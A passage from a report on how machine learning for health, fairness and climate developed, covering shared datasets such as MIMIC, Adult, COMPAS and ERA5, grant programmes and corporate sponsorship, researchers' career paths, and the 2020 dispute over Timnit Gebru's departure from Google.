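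About 60–70% of papers at the specialist venues CHIL, ML4H and MLHC used public data, compared with 25% of the papers that Wu and colleagues took from PubMed, an index of medical literature. Either these venues encourage openness or they attract people who already work with public data.

Wu and colleagues also found that papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. This is only a correlation, although they present it as a benefit of openness. Groups that share their code may also do better work or be better known.

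Code sharing has probably improved somewhat. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* reviewed 86 studies that combined several types of patient data, and 34 (40%) had published code. This is three times the share McDermott and colleagues found, although the two reviews cover different kinds of papers.

### Fairness: three small tables

Fairness researchers needed data that recorded people's sex or race along with some outcome. For years, they mostly used three datasets:

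- **Adult Income** has 48,842 records from a US census survey of 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **German Credit** describes 1,000 loans that a German bank made in the 1970s. The task is to separate good risks from bad ones.
- **COMPAS** covers about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It includes risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that courts used to predict reoffending, and shows whether police arrested each person again within two years.

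All three datasets are free, require no application for access and fit easily on a laptop. Adult and COMPAS each appeared in more than a sixth of the 75 FAccT papers that Laufer and colleagues identified as using an existing dataset.

Data on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, gave fairness researchers a concrete dispute to work on. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published the data in 2016 with its article *Machine Bias*. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims can be true of the same predictions.

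Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 20 do. A program flags some people in each group as high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
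| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

The program meets Northpointe's standard of fairness because flagged people in both groups have an 80% chance of reoffending. It fails ProPublica's standard because harmless people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The program could equalise these rates by flagging 12 more harmless people in group B, for a total of 16 of 80, or 20%. But then only 16 of the 32 flagged people in group B would reoffend, so a flag would mean a 50% chance of reoffending in group B and an 80% chance in group A.

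A better program would not remove the conflict unless it made no false accusations at all. Let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that the share of non-reoffenders flagged must equal

*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

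In the example, *v* and *s* are both 80% in each group, but *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which accounts for the fourfold gap. This result was an intellectual contribution, and the public data helped prompt it. Hundreds of later papers tested new algorithms on data about the same 7,000 defendants, but the result did not depend on that work.

Critics have found serious faults in all three datasets. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) pointed out that $50,000 was a high income in 1994. About 76% of people earned less, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that predicts that everyone earned less than $50,000 is therefore right about three times in four overall, and nearly nine times in ten for women. The researchers also found that changing the threshold could change how well a method for reducing unfairness appeared to work. Some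 published conclusions may therefore depend on a cut-off chosen in the 1990s for another purpose.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the court dataset records arrests, not crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a program can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes. They also objected to using the data as a generic benchmark without knowing how courts use risk scores. The files also contain ordinary mistakes. Matias Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders when they processed the records, which raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

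German Credit may be the worst of the three for this purpose. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), Ulrike Grömping traced the original records and found that the widely used version mislabeled several variables. One category combined single men with women who were not single, so researchers who thought they were measuring discrimination against women could not tell from the data who was a woman.

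The critiques changed practice to some extent. Ding and colleagues released five new prediction tasks based on a much larger census survey, covering every US state and several years. Researchers took these up, and Fairlearn, a popular open-source toolkit for fairness, now offers the new income task alongside Adult. Adding a better benchmark is much easier than persuading everyone to give up the old one, because an author who drops Adult loses the comparison with hundreds of earlier papers, and a reviewer may ask for it back.

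### Climate: good weather data, scattered data elsewhere

Climate researchers had one great advantage in ERA5, a free dataset that meteorologists produce at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation. It covers the global atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. Instruments have not measured the air at every point, so the centre uses a weather model to fill the gaps in a physically consistent way. It starts from an estimate of the atmosphere, runs the model forward a few hours, corrects the result with observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations, and repeats the process through the decades.

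The full weather record is too large for a student with one computer to use easily. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) put it on coarser grids and defined a common task, which was to predict, among other things, the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and the air pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, three and five days ahead. Researchers trained their models on earlier years and tested them on 2017 and 2018. The score was the average error, corrected for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. The benchmark also gave scores for simple guesses and for the European centre's own forecasts, so anyone could see how a new method compared.

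Early neural networks performed much worse than the physical models. By 2023, systems such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed the leading physical model on most of the measures their developers reported, and forecasting centres have since put machine learning models into operation. *WeatherBench 2* let researchers compare these systems at a much finer resolution than the first version.

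It is less clear how much the benchmark itself contributed. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were trained on high-resolution ERA5 data, not WeatherBench's reduced version, and large companies had the computing power to do this without help. The benchmark probably mattered more for attracting smaller groups and for showing early on that the problem was worth attempting. ERA5 was close to indispensable, and its makers had built it for weather and climate science before machine learning researchers took much interest.

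The other areas have plenty of datasets but no equivalent common task. In 2019, the engineering society ASHRAE ran a Kaggle competition to predict buildings' energy use, with data from 1,448 buildings. It attracted 3,614 teams but did not become a standard test that the whole field kept using. For farming, Tseng and colleagues (2021) had to combine 20 datasets to make *CropHarvest*, a collection of about 90,000 labelled locations for identifying crops from satellite images. Researchers who study electricity grids often use artificial test networks because grid operators keep many details of the real ones confidential.

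Three differences between weather and these areas seem to matter. Governments have exchanged weather observations for generations because sharing them improves everyone's forecasts. An electricity company that publishes its data gets little in return and may help a competitor or an attacker. Anyone who predicts Thursday's temperature can check it on Thursday, but checking which crop is growing in a field often means going there or asking the farmer. Forecasters had also agreed on ways to score a forecast long before WeatherBench, whereas one building's owner may care about the total bill and another about peak demand on a hot afternoon.

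The most fundamental obstacle to shared benchmarks is that much climate work is about control rather than prediction. Researchers can score a new forecasting method on old weather records because a forecast doesn't change the weather. But a heating controller changes a building's temperature, so records from a day when the heating stayed on don't show what would have happened if the controller had turned it down at noon. Researchers need a simulator or a real building to test that, and both are harder to share than a file.

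As a result, machine learning researchers put a great deal of effort into weather forecasting, which had the best data in the climate field but was not necessarily where they could cut emissions most. Better forecasts help societies prepare for storms and help grid operators plan for wind and sunshine. But a funder who wanted more research on heating or fertiliser would have had to pay for the kind of groundwork that meteorologists had already done for weather.

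### What keeps a dataset useful

The clearest difference between MIMIC and the old fairness datasets is that MIMIC has been maintained. Users noticed that some laboratory codes had changed by accident in one release, and Johnson and colleagues corrected them three months later. They have also added more recent patients and, since 2022, held back the records of 15,748 people as a future test set. Nobody did anything comparable for Adult, so researchers kept using its 1994 incomes and arbitrary threshold.

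The Pediatric Intensive Care database, also on PhysioNet, suggests that publishing good records is not enough to attract many studies. It covers about 12,900 children at a hospital whose records have Chinese and English labels. According to Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, it has no equivalent of the shared definitions that MIMIC's users maintain, so each team has to work out for itself which labels refer to the same measurement. The paper found only ten eligible machine learning studies. The database is also much smaller and newer than MIMIC, and fewer researchers work on children, so the missing definitions are at most part of the reason there are so few studies.

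Maintaining a shared dataset takes steady funding. MIMIC's *Acknowledgements* lists NIH grants that ran from 2003 to 2018, and the project asks users to cite it because citations are its main way of justifying more funding. This reliance on citations is understandable, but it rewards a dataset for producing papers, whether or not any patient benefits. Depending on one government also carries risks. In March 2025, PhysioNet announced in its *2025 News* (2025) that the NIH was reviewing the repository for possible changes to comply with the administration's directives.

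A dataset can become harder to access even when its data do not change. In July 2025, PhysioNet had to block users in China, Russia and four other countries from some of its datasets because of new US rules on sensitive personal data. In June 2026, it warned of significant delays in approving applications after staff changes. It also forbids users to send MIMIC records to online services that might keep them, and recommends that they run language models on their own computers. This policy protects patients but makes some of the strongest AI models harder to use. Adult and COMPAS have none of these restrictions, which helps explain why they were so popular with newcomers.

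Johnson and colleagues deliberately left implausible values in MIMIC because a model in a real hospital would encounter them too. This made the dataset more realistic, but its records still come from one place. Clifford notes that the public electrocardiogram collections come mostly from the United States, with a few from Europe, China and Brazil, and that African patients are entirely missing from the models published so far.

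Benchmark designers neglected the link to a decision more often than any other property. Forecasters and the people who rely on them act on predictions of temperature and wind, and a clinic in Brazil has to choose whom to send for a blood test. The Adult dataset is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. It is hard to think of anyone who needs that prediction, so a better score has no obvious value outside research. Likewise, a better score on an AI safety benchmark is useful only if it changes what someone builds or releases.

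None of these properties is necessary for a dataset to be popular, and none guarantees it. Researchers have used Adult for about three decades, although it has had little maintenance, its realism is questionable and it isn't tied to a decision. MIMIC-III still had 319 registered visitors in August 2026 and over 1,000 in February, according to PhysioNet's *Metrics*, even though its team has replaced it with a newer version. Researchers keep using old datasets partly because other researchers used them before, so a long life or a high citation count is weak evidence that a dataset is still good.

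## What did grants and sponsorship pay for?

Maintaining datasets, running workshops and training students all cost money. Climate Change AI has given out $4.9 million from foundations and a technology company, mostly in one-year grants. The US government has funded health researchers for decades. Fairness researchers got money from government, foundations and the companies whose systems they study, and the company money started a long argument about the researchers' independence.

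### Climate: one-year grants with a dataset attached

Climate Change AI (2021) launched its Innovation Grants in August 2021 with money from the philanthropic organisations Quadrature Climate Foundation and Schmidt Futures. It argued that climate projects lacked data and other infrastructure, and that too little knowledge passed between fields. Google DeepMind and the Global Methane Hub, which funds efforts to cut methane emissions, later replaced Schmidt Futures. The Canada Hub of Future Earth, a research network, administered the money.

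Teams could request up to $150,000 for a year's work under Climate Change AI's 2024 *Call for Proposals*. A team's leader had to work at a university in one of the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, but could pass any share of the money to partners elsewhere, including companies and charities. The university could keep at most 10% for overheads, far less than many American universities normally charge.

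The grant rules suit useful work that a conference reviewer might find dull. Reviewers gave no extra credit for a new machine learning technique, and the organisers welcomed negative results if the team had tested its idea well. The organisers also gave priority to work that other funders tend to neglect, such as projects that fall between disciplines. Almost every team had to publish a documented dataset or simulator no later than a year after the grant ended. Teams also had to publish anything else they made, such as a trained model, under an open licence.

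The award announcements, by Climate Change AI (2022), Climate Change AI (2024) and Climate Change AI (2026), show how competitive the grants became:

| Awards announced | Projects | Proposals | Success rate | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 13 | almost 200 | about 7% | $1.8 million | $138,000 |
| June 2024 | 9 | not stated | unknown | $1.4 million | about $150,000 |
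| April 2026 | 12 | over 400 | under 3% | $1.7 million | $142,000 |
| All rounds | 34 | | | $4.9 million | $144,000 |

The last round probably combined two competitions. The open call in 2024 offered up to $1.4 million, and Climate Change AI's invitation-only *Call for Proposals* for energy datasets in 2025 offered another $300,000. Together they make $1.7 million. The winners also include an energy project whose listed partners are all in Madagascar, and the open call's rules would not have let such a team lead a proposal. If two of the 12 winners came through the invitation-only call, the success rate in the open competition was closer to 2.5%.

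In the first round, the programme had enough money to fund only 13 of the 50 proposals that reviewers rated as outstanding. Funding all 50 at the average grant would have cost about $6.9 million, more than the programme has awarded in all three rounds combined.

A success rate below 3% also takes up a lot of applicants' time. The open call allowed a project description of up to 12 pages, along with a budget and CVs. If each of 400 teams spent two weeks of one person's time on this, they spent about 16 years of work competing for 12 one-year projects. Some of that work was still useful, because teams could send a rejected proposal to another funder or try again.

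### What the climate grants produced

Three projects from the first round give some idea of what $140,000 can do.

The first was a $145,000 grant to Georgia Tech and Catalyst Cooperative, a group that cleans up public data on American energy. US power companies report their finances to one federal agency and their plants' physical operations to another, and the two sets of records share no identifiers. Anyone who wants to show that closing a coal plant would save money has to match them by hand. Catalyst Cooperative's *Entity matching with Splink to connect FERC to EIA* describes software that does this automatically. Tested on records that people had already matched, the software found a match for 84%, up from 73% with the previous method, and 94% of its matches were correct, up from 90%.

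Catalyst built the matching into software that it runs every night, so the links stay current as new records come in. It finished the grant work at the end of 2023 and then got money from the Mozilla Foundation to extend the method to company ownership. Catalyst had been running its data project since 2017 and had other funders, so it could maintain the new software as part of that project. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *The Public Utility Data Liberation Project*, the wider project's estimated annual budget is $155,900, slightly more than the original grant.

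The second project received $137,000 to improve weather forecasts for two to six weeks ahead, which water and fire managers use to prepare for droughts and wildfires. In *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting*, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to correct the systematic errors of a leading physical model. The correction improved the skill of temperature forecasts for the mainland United States by 60–90%. Skill had been only 0.18 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even the improved forecasts were far from perfect.

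The climate grant was only partly responsible for the result. The team also had support from Microsoft, two US agencies and a Brazilian funder. According to Climate Change AI's project summary, *Adaptive Learning Techniques for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, the researchers had already built a similar correction for an American forecasting model. The grant helped them apply this promising idea to a better model.

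The third project was published at ICML, a mainstream machine learning venue. In *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*, Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to estimate which species live at a location from its coordinates. They hoped to bring more machine learning researchers to the problem. *MIND the Gap* (2026), a paper on how to represent places in machine learning, cites their work, which is some sign that researchers in the area still remember it.

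These three projects are easy to trace because they left papers or software behind, so they are probably better than average. The 2026 announcement gives the number of participating institutions (97, in 26 countries), but not how many of the required datasets the teams have released or how many projects led to a working system, which would be more useful for judging the programme.

The grants may also have ended. Climate Change AI says on its programme page that it has no future calls planned and asks potential partners to get in touch.

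### Health: a long commitment from one government

The NIH paid for PhysioNet's launch and has funded it ever since. Clifford describes a grant with three aims: sharing data, sharing software and running the annual competitions. Google, the software company MathWorks, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the engineering society IEEE have also supported the competitions. PhysioNet has kept going with only two members of the original team, but it has never had to do so without NIH funding. A one-year grant could have paid for a first release of MIMIC, but not for the years of maintenance since.

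The NIH has also paid for newer programmes. According to Penn State, it planned to invest $130 million over four years in Bridge2AI, which creates biomedical datasets designed for machine learning. The $130 million is about 26 times the total of the climate grants. Bridge2AI projects have also trained people. *Fostering Multidisciplinary Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Education* lists a bootcamp, summer schools, hackathons and accredited workshops for clinicians.

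A planned second stage would put the datasets to use. NIH's *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026) forecasts $7 million for three to five centres that will start in August 2027 and develop ways to test whether biomedical AI is trustworthy and reproducible. The $7 million covers only one of the second stage's two parts, so it cannot be compared directly with the original $130 million.

AIM-AHEAD, which the NIH launched in July 2021, spends its money on people and institutions that usually miss out on research funding. It offers fellowships, pilot grants, computing and help with regulations. It supported over 650 researchers and institutions between 2021 and 2024, according to *AIM-AHEAD Council of Councils Working Group Report* (Gregurick, Johnston and King, 2025).

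The review panel behind that count found that one-year awards were too short. According to NIH's *AIM-AHEAD Council of Councils Working Group* (2025), designing a programme and choosing participants took about four months, which left eight for training. Trainees then needed access to patient data and a decision from an ethics board before they could start their projects, often at institutions where few staff knew the process. The panel recommended training awards of two or three years.

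The climate grants also last a year, but teams under the 2024 call could request a no-cost extension of up to another year, and many climate datasets contain no patient data that needs privacy protection. AIM-AHEAD has since offered some longer awards. Its *Call for Proposals* for research on differences in health outcomes planned about eight two-year projects of up to $800,000 each. That competition could cost about $6.4 million, more than Climate Change AI has awarded in total.

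AIM-AHEAD's results are hard to assess. It gave mentored training to 387 investigators, who reported gains in skills and credibility. AIM-AHEAD's *Advancing Together* reports 17 publications and 12 grant applications from the 18 award holders in its northeastern region in the year to July 2025. It also reports nearly 1,055 "milestone deliverables", but an outsider can learn very little from that figure. The review panel recommended tracking trainees' careers, which would show whether they stayed in the field. The panel also said that sustaining the programme in the long term without federal money was a key challenge.

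### Fairness: public money, foundations and company money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon ran a joint programme on fairness in AI, with awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The two funders each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In 2022, NSF announced up to $9.5 million, and Amazon Science reports that this went to 13 projects. That is an average of up to $730,000 per project, five times the size of a typical climate grant. NSF has since archived the programme.

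Foundations have paid for some work that companies are less likely to support. In 2017, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and other donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. In 2021, a year after her disputed departure from Google, the fairness researcher Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

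Amazon took no part in choosing the winners of the joint programme, but critics thought this was not enough. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued that companies were using their money to shape research on AI's effects, and that the NSF was lending Amazon the credibility of a public selection process. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants may be willing to fund research on making the rankings fairer, but much less willing to fund research on whether employers should use such software at all. It can influence the field by funding the first topic, even if independent reviewers choose every project.

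The NSF saw companies' involvement in choosing research questions as an advantage. Its *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* argues that companies can apply results quickly if researchers frame their questions around real data and systems. The argument is reasonable, since companies have the data and can change their products. But it also implies that the partnership affects which questions researchers ask, which is what worried Benkler.

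Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made a similar case about FAccT in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They compared the conference with medicine and public health, where researchers have long worried about companies funding studies of their own products. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded trials report favourable results more often than other trials.

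The evidence for fairness research is weaker. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This shows that company money is common, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. FAccT's heavy focus on evaluation over law and policy fits the critics' account, but that focus would also be likely if the conference mostly attracted computer scientists. A better test would compare the topics studied by researchers with and without company money, ideally before and after the funded researchers received it.

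ACM FAccT's organisers responded mainly with rules and disclosure. The conference has a sponsorship policy that covers its 2020 meeting, and its website lists disclosures of funding sources for 2022 and 2023. The organisers also suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021, after the company had pushed out both leaders of its AI ethics team. But a sponsorship policy can't do much about the grants and salaries that researchers receive elsewhere, which are probably a stronger influence than conference sponsorship.

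Public funders' disclosure is also incomplete. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that its list of awards shows only NSF's share of each budget, so the total of those figures leaves out Amazon's contribution.

### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

Federal cuts probably threatened fairness research the most. In April 2025, the NSF announced that it would end grants that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. It cancelled well over a thousand grants that year, across all subjects. The NSF's joint programme with Amazon had already made its last awards in 2022, but the cuts made a successor less likely. They also gave researchers who study racial bias in software a reason to describe their work in other terms.

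In health, AIM-AHEAD kept its funding but changed its stated purpose. *Community perspectives on AI/ML and health equity* gives the original aim as advancing health equity and the diversity of researchers. By 2025, the NIH described the aim as improving the health of all Americans. AIM-AHEAD's *Year 4 Call for Proposals Released* notes that race, ethnicity and sex play no part in selection. The programme still made 77 awards in that funding cycle, and some of the new projects study differences in health outcomes, so much of the work seems to have continued.

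Other health researchers did worse. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let the NIH cancel about $783 million in grants across medicine, many of them connected to diversity. Bridge2AI's smaller second stage is harder to interpret because its money comes from the NIH's Common Fund, which is meant to start programmes rather than support them forever, so spending might have fallen anyway.

The climate grants use private money, which protected them from direct cuts, but the projects still relied on the federal government. The Catalyst team's software depends on records that two federal agencies collect. The forecasting team had a grant from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's research office, which the White House proposed to abolish in its 2026 budget. Congress kept funding the office, which private grants of $150,000 could not have replaced.

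### What lasted after the money stopped

The seed grants produced lasting results when someone else was ready to maintain them. Catalyst's matching software survived because an existing organisation ran it every night and could raise more money. A published method like the species-mapping network needs less maintenance, because other researchers can build on the paper. A new dataset is less likely to last without an organisation to maintain it. Climate Change AI allowed teams to apply for a second grant to continue a project, but a competition with a success rate below 3% is a poor way to pay for maintenance.

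Nobody knows how much of PhysioNet would survive without NIH funding. Other institutions could copy its open recordings, but sharing the patient records requires staff to approve users and enforce agreements. PhysioNet has lasted longer than anything the seed grants produced, but it depends on one funder.

Company money has been a less durable source of research grants. Amazon's programme stopped after three rounds, and the projects it funded had to find their next grants elsewhere. FAccT was in a stronger position because it had several sources of income, including registration fees, and kept meeting every year after suspending Google's sponsorship.

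Funders have to trade off starting projects against maintaining them. The $4.9 million that Climate Change AI gave to 34 projects could have maintained one data project of Catalyst's size for about 31 years. Few funders would want to commit all their money to a single dataset before knowing whether anyone will use it. It would make more sense to fund many small projects first, then set aside part of the budget to maintain the few that people outside the original team rely on.

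## How did people enter these fields, and could they build careers there?

Courses, mentors and shared datasets help newcomers finish a first project, and a one-year grant can pay for it. Staying in the field for five years depends more on jobs, promotion and the number of senior posts, which community organisers can do little about.

Suppose a summer school takes 100 students, and 60 of them go on to publish a first paper about heating buildings efficiently. Five years later, six have research posts on the subject, ten work for heating companies, and 44 have moved to advertising or chatbots because nobody in the field was hiring. The school did very well at bringing people into the field, and better teaching would not have created jobs for the 44. A study of publications would count the ten at heating companies as having left, but they may do more to get the research used outside academia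 than the six who stayed.

Many newcomers to research do not stay long. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) followed 15,331 people whose first computer science paper had only newcomers as authors. About half published again, and 28% were still active in the third year. The 158,870 people who started with an established co-author did better on both measures. Guidance from these co-authors may have helped, but many were probably doctoral supervisors, whose students have to keep publishing anyway.

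In learning analytics, which uses data to study how students learn, only 15–30% of first-time authors at the field's main conference published there again within three years, according to *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026). Almost all of the conference's most prolific authors had started in its first five years. The same figures for FAccT or CHIL could be calculated from their proceedings and would be more informative than attendance.

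### Climate: summer schools and mentors

Climate Change AI held its first summer school online in August 2022. According to the organization, climate specialists took a track on AI, and AI specialists took a track on climate change. They then formed mixed teams, each with a mentor, and worked on projects they could later submit to the climate workshop.

In 2023, the organisation split the school into an online course open to everyone and a selective week at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The online course had over 10,000 registrants from more than 160 countries. Its recorded lectures had nearly 60,000 views when Climate Change AI published its review of the year. The programme had 16 lectures, so they averaged fewer than 4,000 views each, and many registrants probably missed most of the course. Thousands more joined in 2024. There was no summer school in 2025, but the online course returned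 in 2026 with a fee of $10 or $30, depending on the participant's country, and waivers for people who could not pay.

The week in Montreal was much harder to get into. It had 27 participants in 2023, and in 2024 it took 34 of over 850 applicants, or 4%. The 2024 group formed ten teams. Before arriving, each team chose its data and thought about who would use the result. Climate Change AI (2024) lists projects on flood warnings in Kenya, shrinking glaciers in Peru and solar panel wear. Participants also trained in responsible AI and in working with people from other disciplines, and they pitched their projects to judges at the end. In both years, the climate workshop at NeurIPS accepted work from several teams.

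The school helped people finish a first joint project, but many of them were not new to the field. Climate Change AI published profiles of 24 participants from 2023. About half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and several were already applying machine learning to climate problems. One was using it to speed up greenhouse gas monitoring.

Evidence about their later careers consists mostly of testimonials. One participant called the 2023 school "a turning point in my career", and Mila reports that a team working on household electricity kept working after the week ended. The names on Climate Change AI's website are slightly better evidence. At least 12 of the 61 people who went to Montreal seem to have volunteered for the organisation afterwards. Ten were among the 20 teaching assistants that Climate Change AI (2026) lists for the latest online course, another helped to organise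 it, and one more joined the core team. This helps the organisation, but the roles are unpaid, so they don't show whether participants found jobs.

Finding out more about the careers of 61 people might take a few days of searching the web by hand. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* describes a similar search by researchers at EMBL, a European life-science institute, for 2,284 of its former doctoral students and postdocs. They found the current role of 2,035 (89%) and a detailed career history for 71%.

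Even less is known about the workshop's mentorship programme, which ran again in 2026. Climate Change AI gives no figures for how many mentoring pairs it forms or how many of their papers are accepted. It does not guarantee every applicant a mentor or expect pairs to stay in touch. Because contact is brief, the programme is better suited to improving a first submission than to supporting a career.

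Some of the community's founders have built successful academic careers. Donti and Rolnick, the 2019 survey's two lead authors, are now an assistant professor at MIT and an associate professor at McGill University, respectively. But founders of a successful organisation are not typical, and a newcomer in 2026 cannot repeat what they did.

The wider job market for climate work looks difficult. Work on Climate's *Our 2025 Community Impact Report* (2026) found that 51% of the job seekers in its online community were trying to move in from another field, and described the supply of climate jobs as "ever-dwindling". The report covers all climate jobs, not just those in machine learning. People with machine learning skills have better options than most, but many of those options are outside climate work. Stanford ML Group, which runs a two-term bootcamp on AI and climate change, lists OpenAI, Scale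 AI and Meta among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say how many alumni there are or what they work on at those companies. The bootcamp may well have been very good for these students' careers without keeping them in the field.

### Health: training people who understand both sides

A machine learning researcher can start climate work with weather data without meeting a forecaster, but medical data are hard to interpret without a clinician. Adibi and colleagues describe ML4H's 2024 roundtable on working across disciplines, where participants wanted teams to include "bilinguals" who can translate between engineers and clinicians. Participants also suggested that computer scientists visit clinics and clinicians visit technical labs.

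Datathons are a quick way to bring clinicians and data scientists together. MIT Critical Data, a group led by the intensive-care physician Leo Anthony Celi, has organised them since 2014, often using MIMIC data. A clinician might ask whether patients who get a certain drug early do better. Data scientists extract the records and run the analysis, while the clinician might explain that doctors give the drug early only to the sickest patients, which would make it look harmful. After a weekend, the team has a preliminary answer and its members know whether they want to work together again. Celi and colleagues also teach a semester-long course at MIT in which mixed teams work on such questions.

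Doctoral programmes take the training further. Students in the joint Harvard–MIT programme in health sciences and technology, which dates from 1970, take medical school classes and spend time with patients as well as doing engineering research. In 2019, the UK government funded 16 doctoral training centres in AI, at least four of which specialised in health or biomedicine. A doctorate provides three or more years of salary, supervision and access to data, so it helps people enter a field and stay in it for a while.

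*Behind the Paper Explosion* identified 26,104 people who published their first computer science paper in 2024 after publishing in another field. Over 10,000 of them (39.6%) came from the life sciences and medicine. Some may have been co-authors on a single project, and the figure doesn't show how many will continue in computer science.

People who want to stay in health can work for universities, hospitals or technology companies. Universities offer independence, and a joint post in computer science and medicine can give a researcher colleagues in both fields. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who used MIMIC as a doctoral student and helped to found ML4H and CHIL, first became a professor of both subjects at the University of Toronto, then moved to MIT. Hospitals offer patients' data and a chance to see a tool in use, but physicians there have to fit research around clinical work. Technology companies usually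 pay the most, and industry has become the default for people with AI doctorates. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 71% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia. In 2011, each share was around 41%.

Researchers who move into industry can keep working on health, since drug companies, device makers and the large technology companies all hire people for medical AI. This variety of employers is probably health's biggest advantage in keeping people. Someone whose grant runs out at a hospital can look for similar work at a company, whereas a specialist in crop mapping, for example, has fewer employers to choose from.

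It is still hard to say how many people stay in these fields. *Career Trajectories and Role Differentiation among Master's-Level Health Informatics Graduates* traced the jobs graduates held, which is more useful than the usual method of analysing job adverts. But health informatics includes a lot of work on running hospitals' information systems, so its graduates' careers are a poor guide to those of machine learning researchers.

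### Fairness: university posts and company teams

Fairness researchers had a less obvious place in universities, because the subject falls between computer science, law and social science. Some departments have accommodated it. One of the UK's 16 doctoral centres, at the University of Bath, trains students from several disciplines in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. Moritz Hardt, who started the FAT/ML workshop with Solon Barocas, became a professor at Berkeley and then a director at a Max Planck Institute in Germany.

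Companies hired too, and from about 2018 the large technology companies built up teams for AI ethics, or "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies, and its author list gives an idea of where established fairness researchers work. Five of the nine authors, including Barocas, are at Microsoft Research, three are at Carnegie Mellon University, and one is at a law school. This is just one group of collaborators, but they work for the field's three main kinds of employer.

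Jobs on teams that had to change products turned out to be less secure than jobs in research labs, although the first conflict to attract wide attention was about a research paper.

### The dispute at Google

In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside researchers about the risks of large language models. Google told them to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Gebru set conditions for staying at the company, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing Google of claiming to support diversity without acting on it.

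Gebru says Google then fired her, partly because of that message (Columbia Journalism Review). Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted (Fortune, 2020). An email from another manager, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, partly supports each account. The manager treated her departure as a resignation but ended her employment sooner than she had proposed, because her message was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

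They also disagreed about the paper. Dean said that it ignored relevant research and that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google rarely enforced this rule. NDTV (2020) reported that more than 1,200 Google employees signed a protest letter calling the incident "unprecedented research censorship". More than 1,500 academics also protested.

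In February 2021, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared at FAccT a month later. Google had lost two of its best-known researchers, but both stayed in the field. Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face, and Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute. Google also announced that it would double its AI ethics staff to 200.

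### The cuts at Twitter and Microsoft

Twitter's ethics team studied the company's own algorithms and published the results. In 2021, for example, it reported that the photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter largely stopped using the tool. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half its staff, including nearly the whole ethics team. Musk said there was no choice because Twitter was losing over $4 million a day. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, went on to co-found Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. Kristian Lum, another senior member, moved to the University of Chicago.

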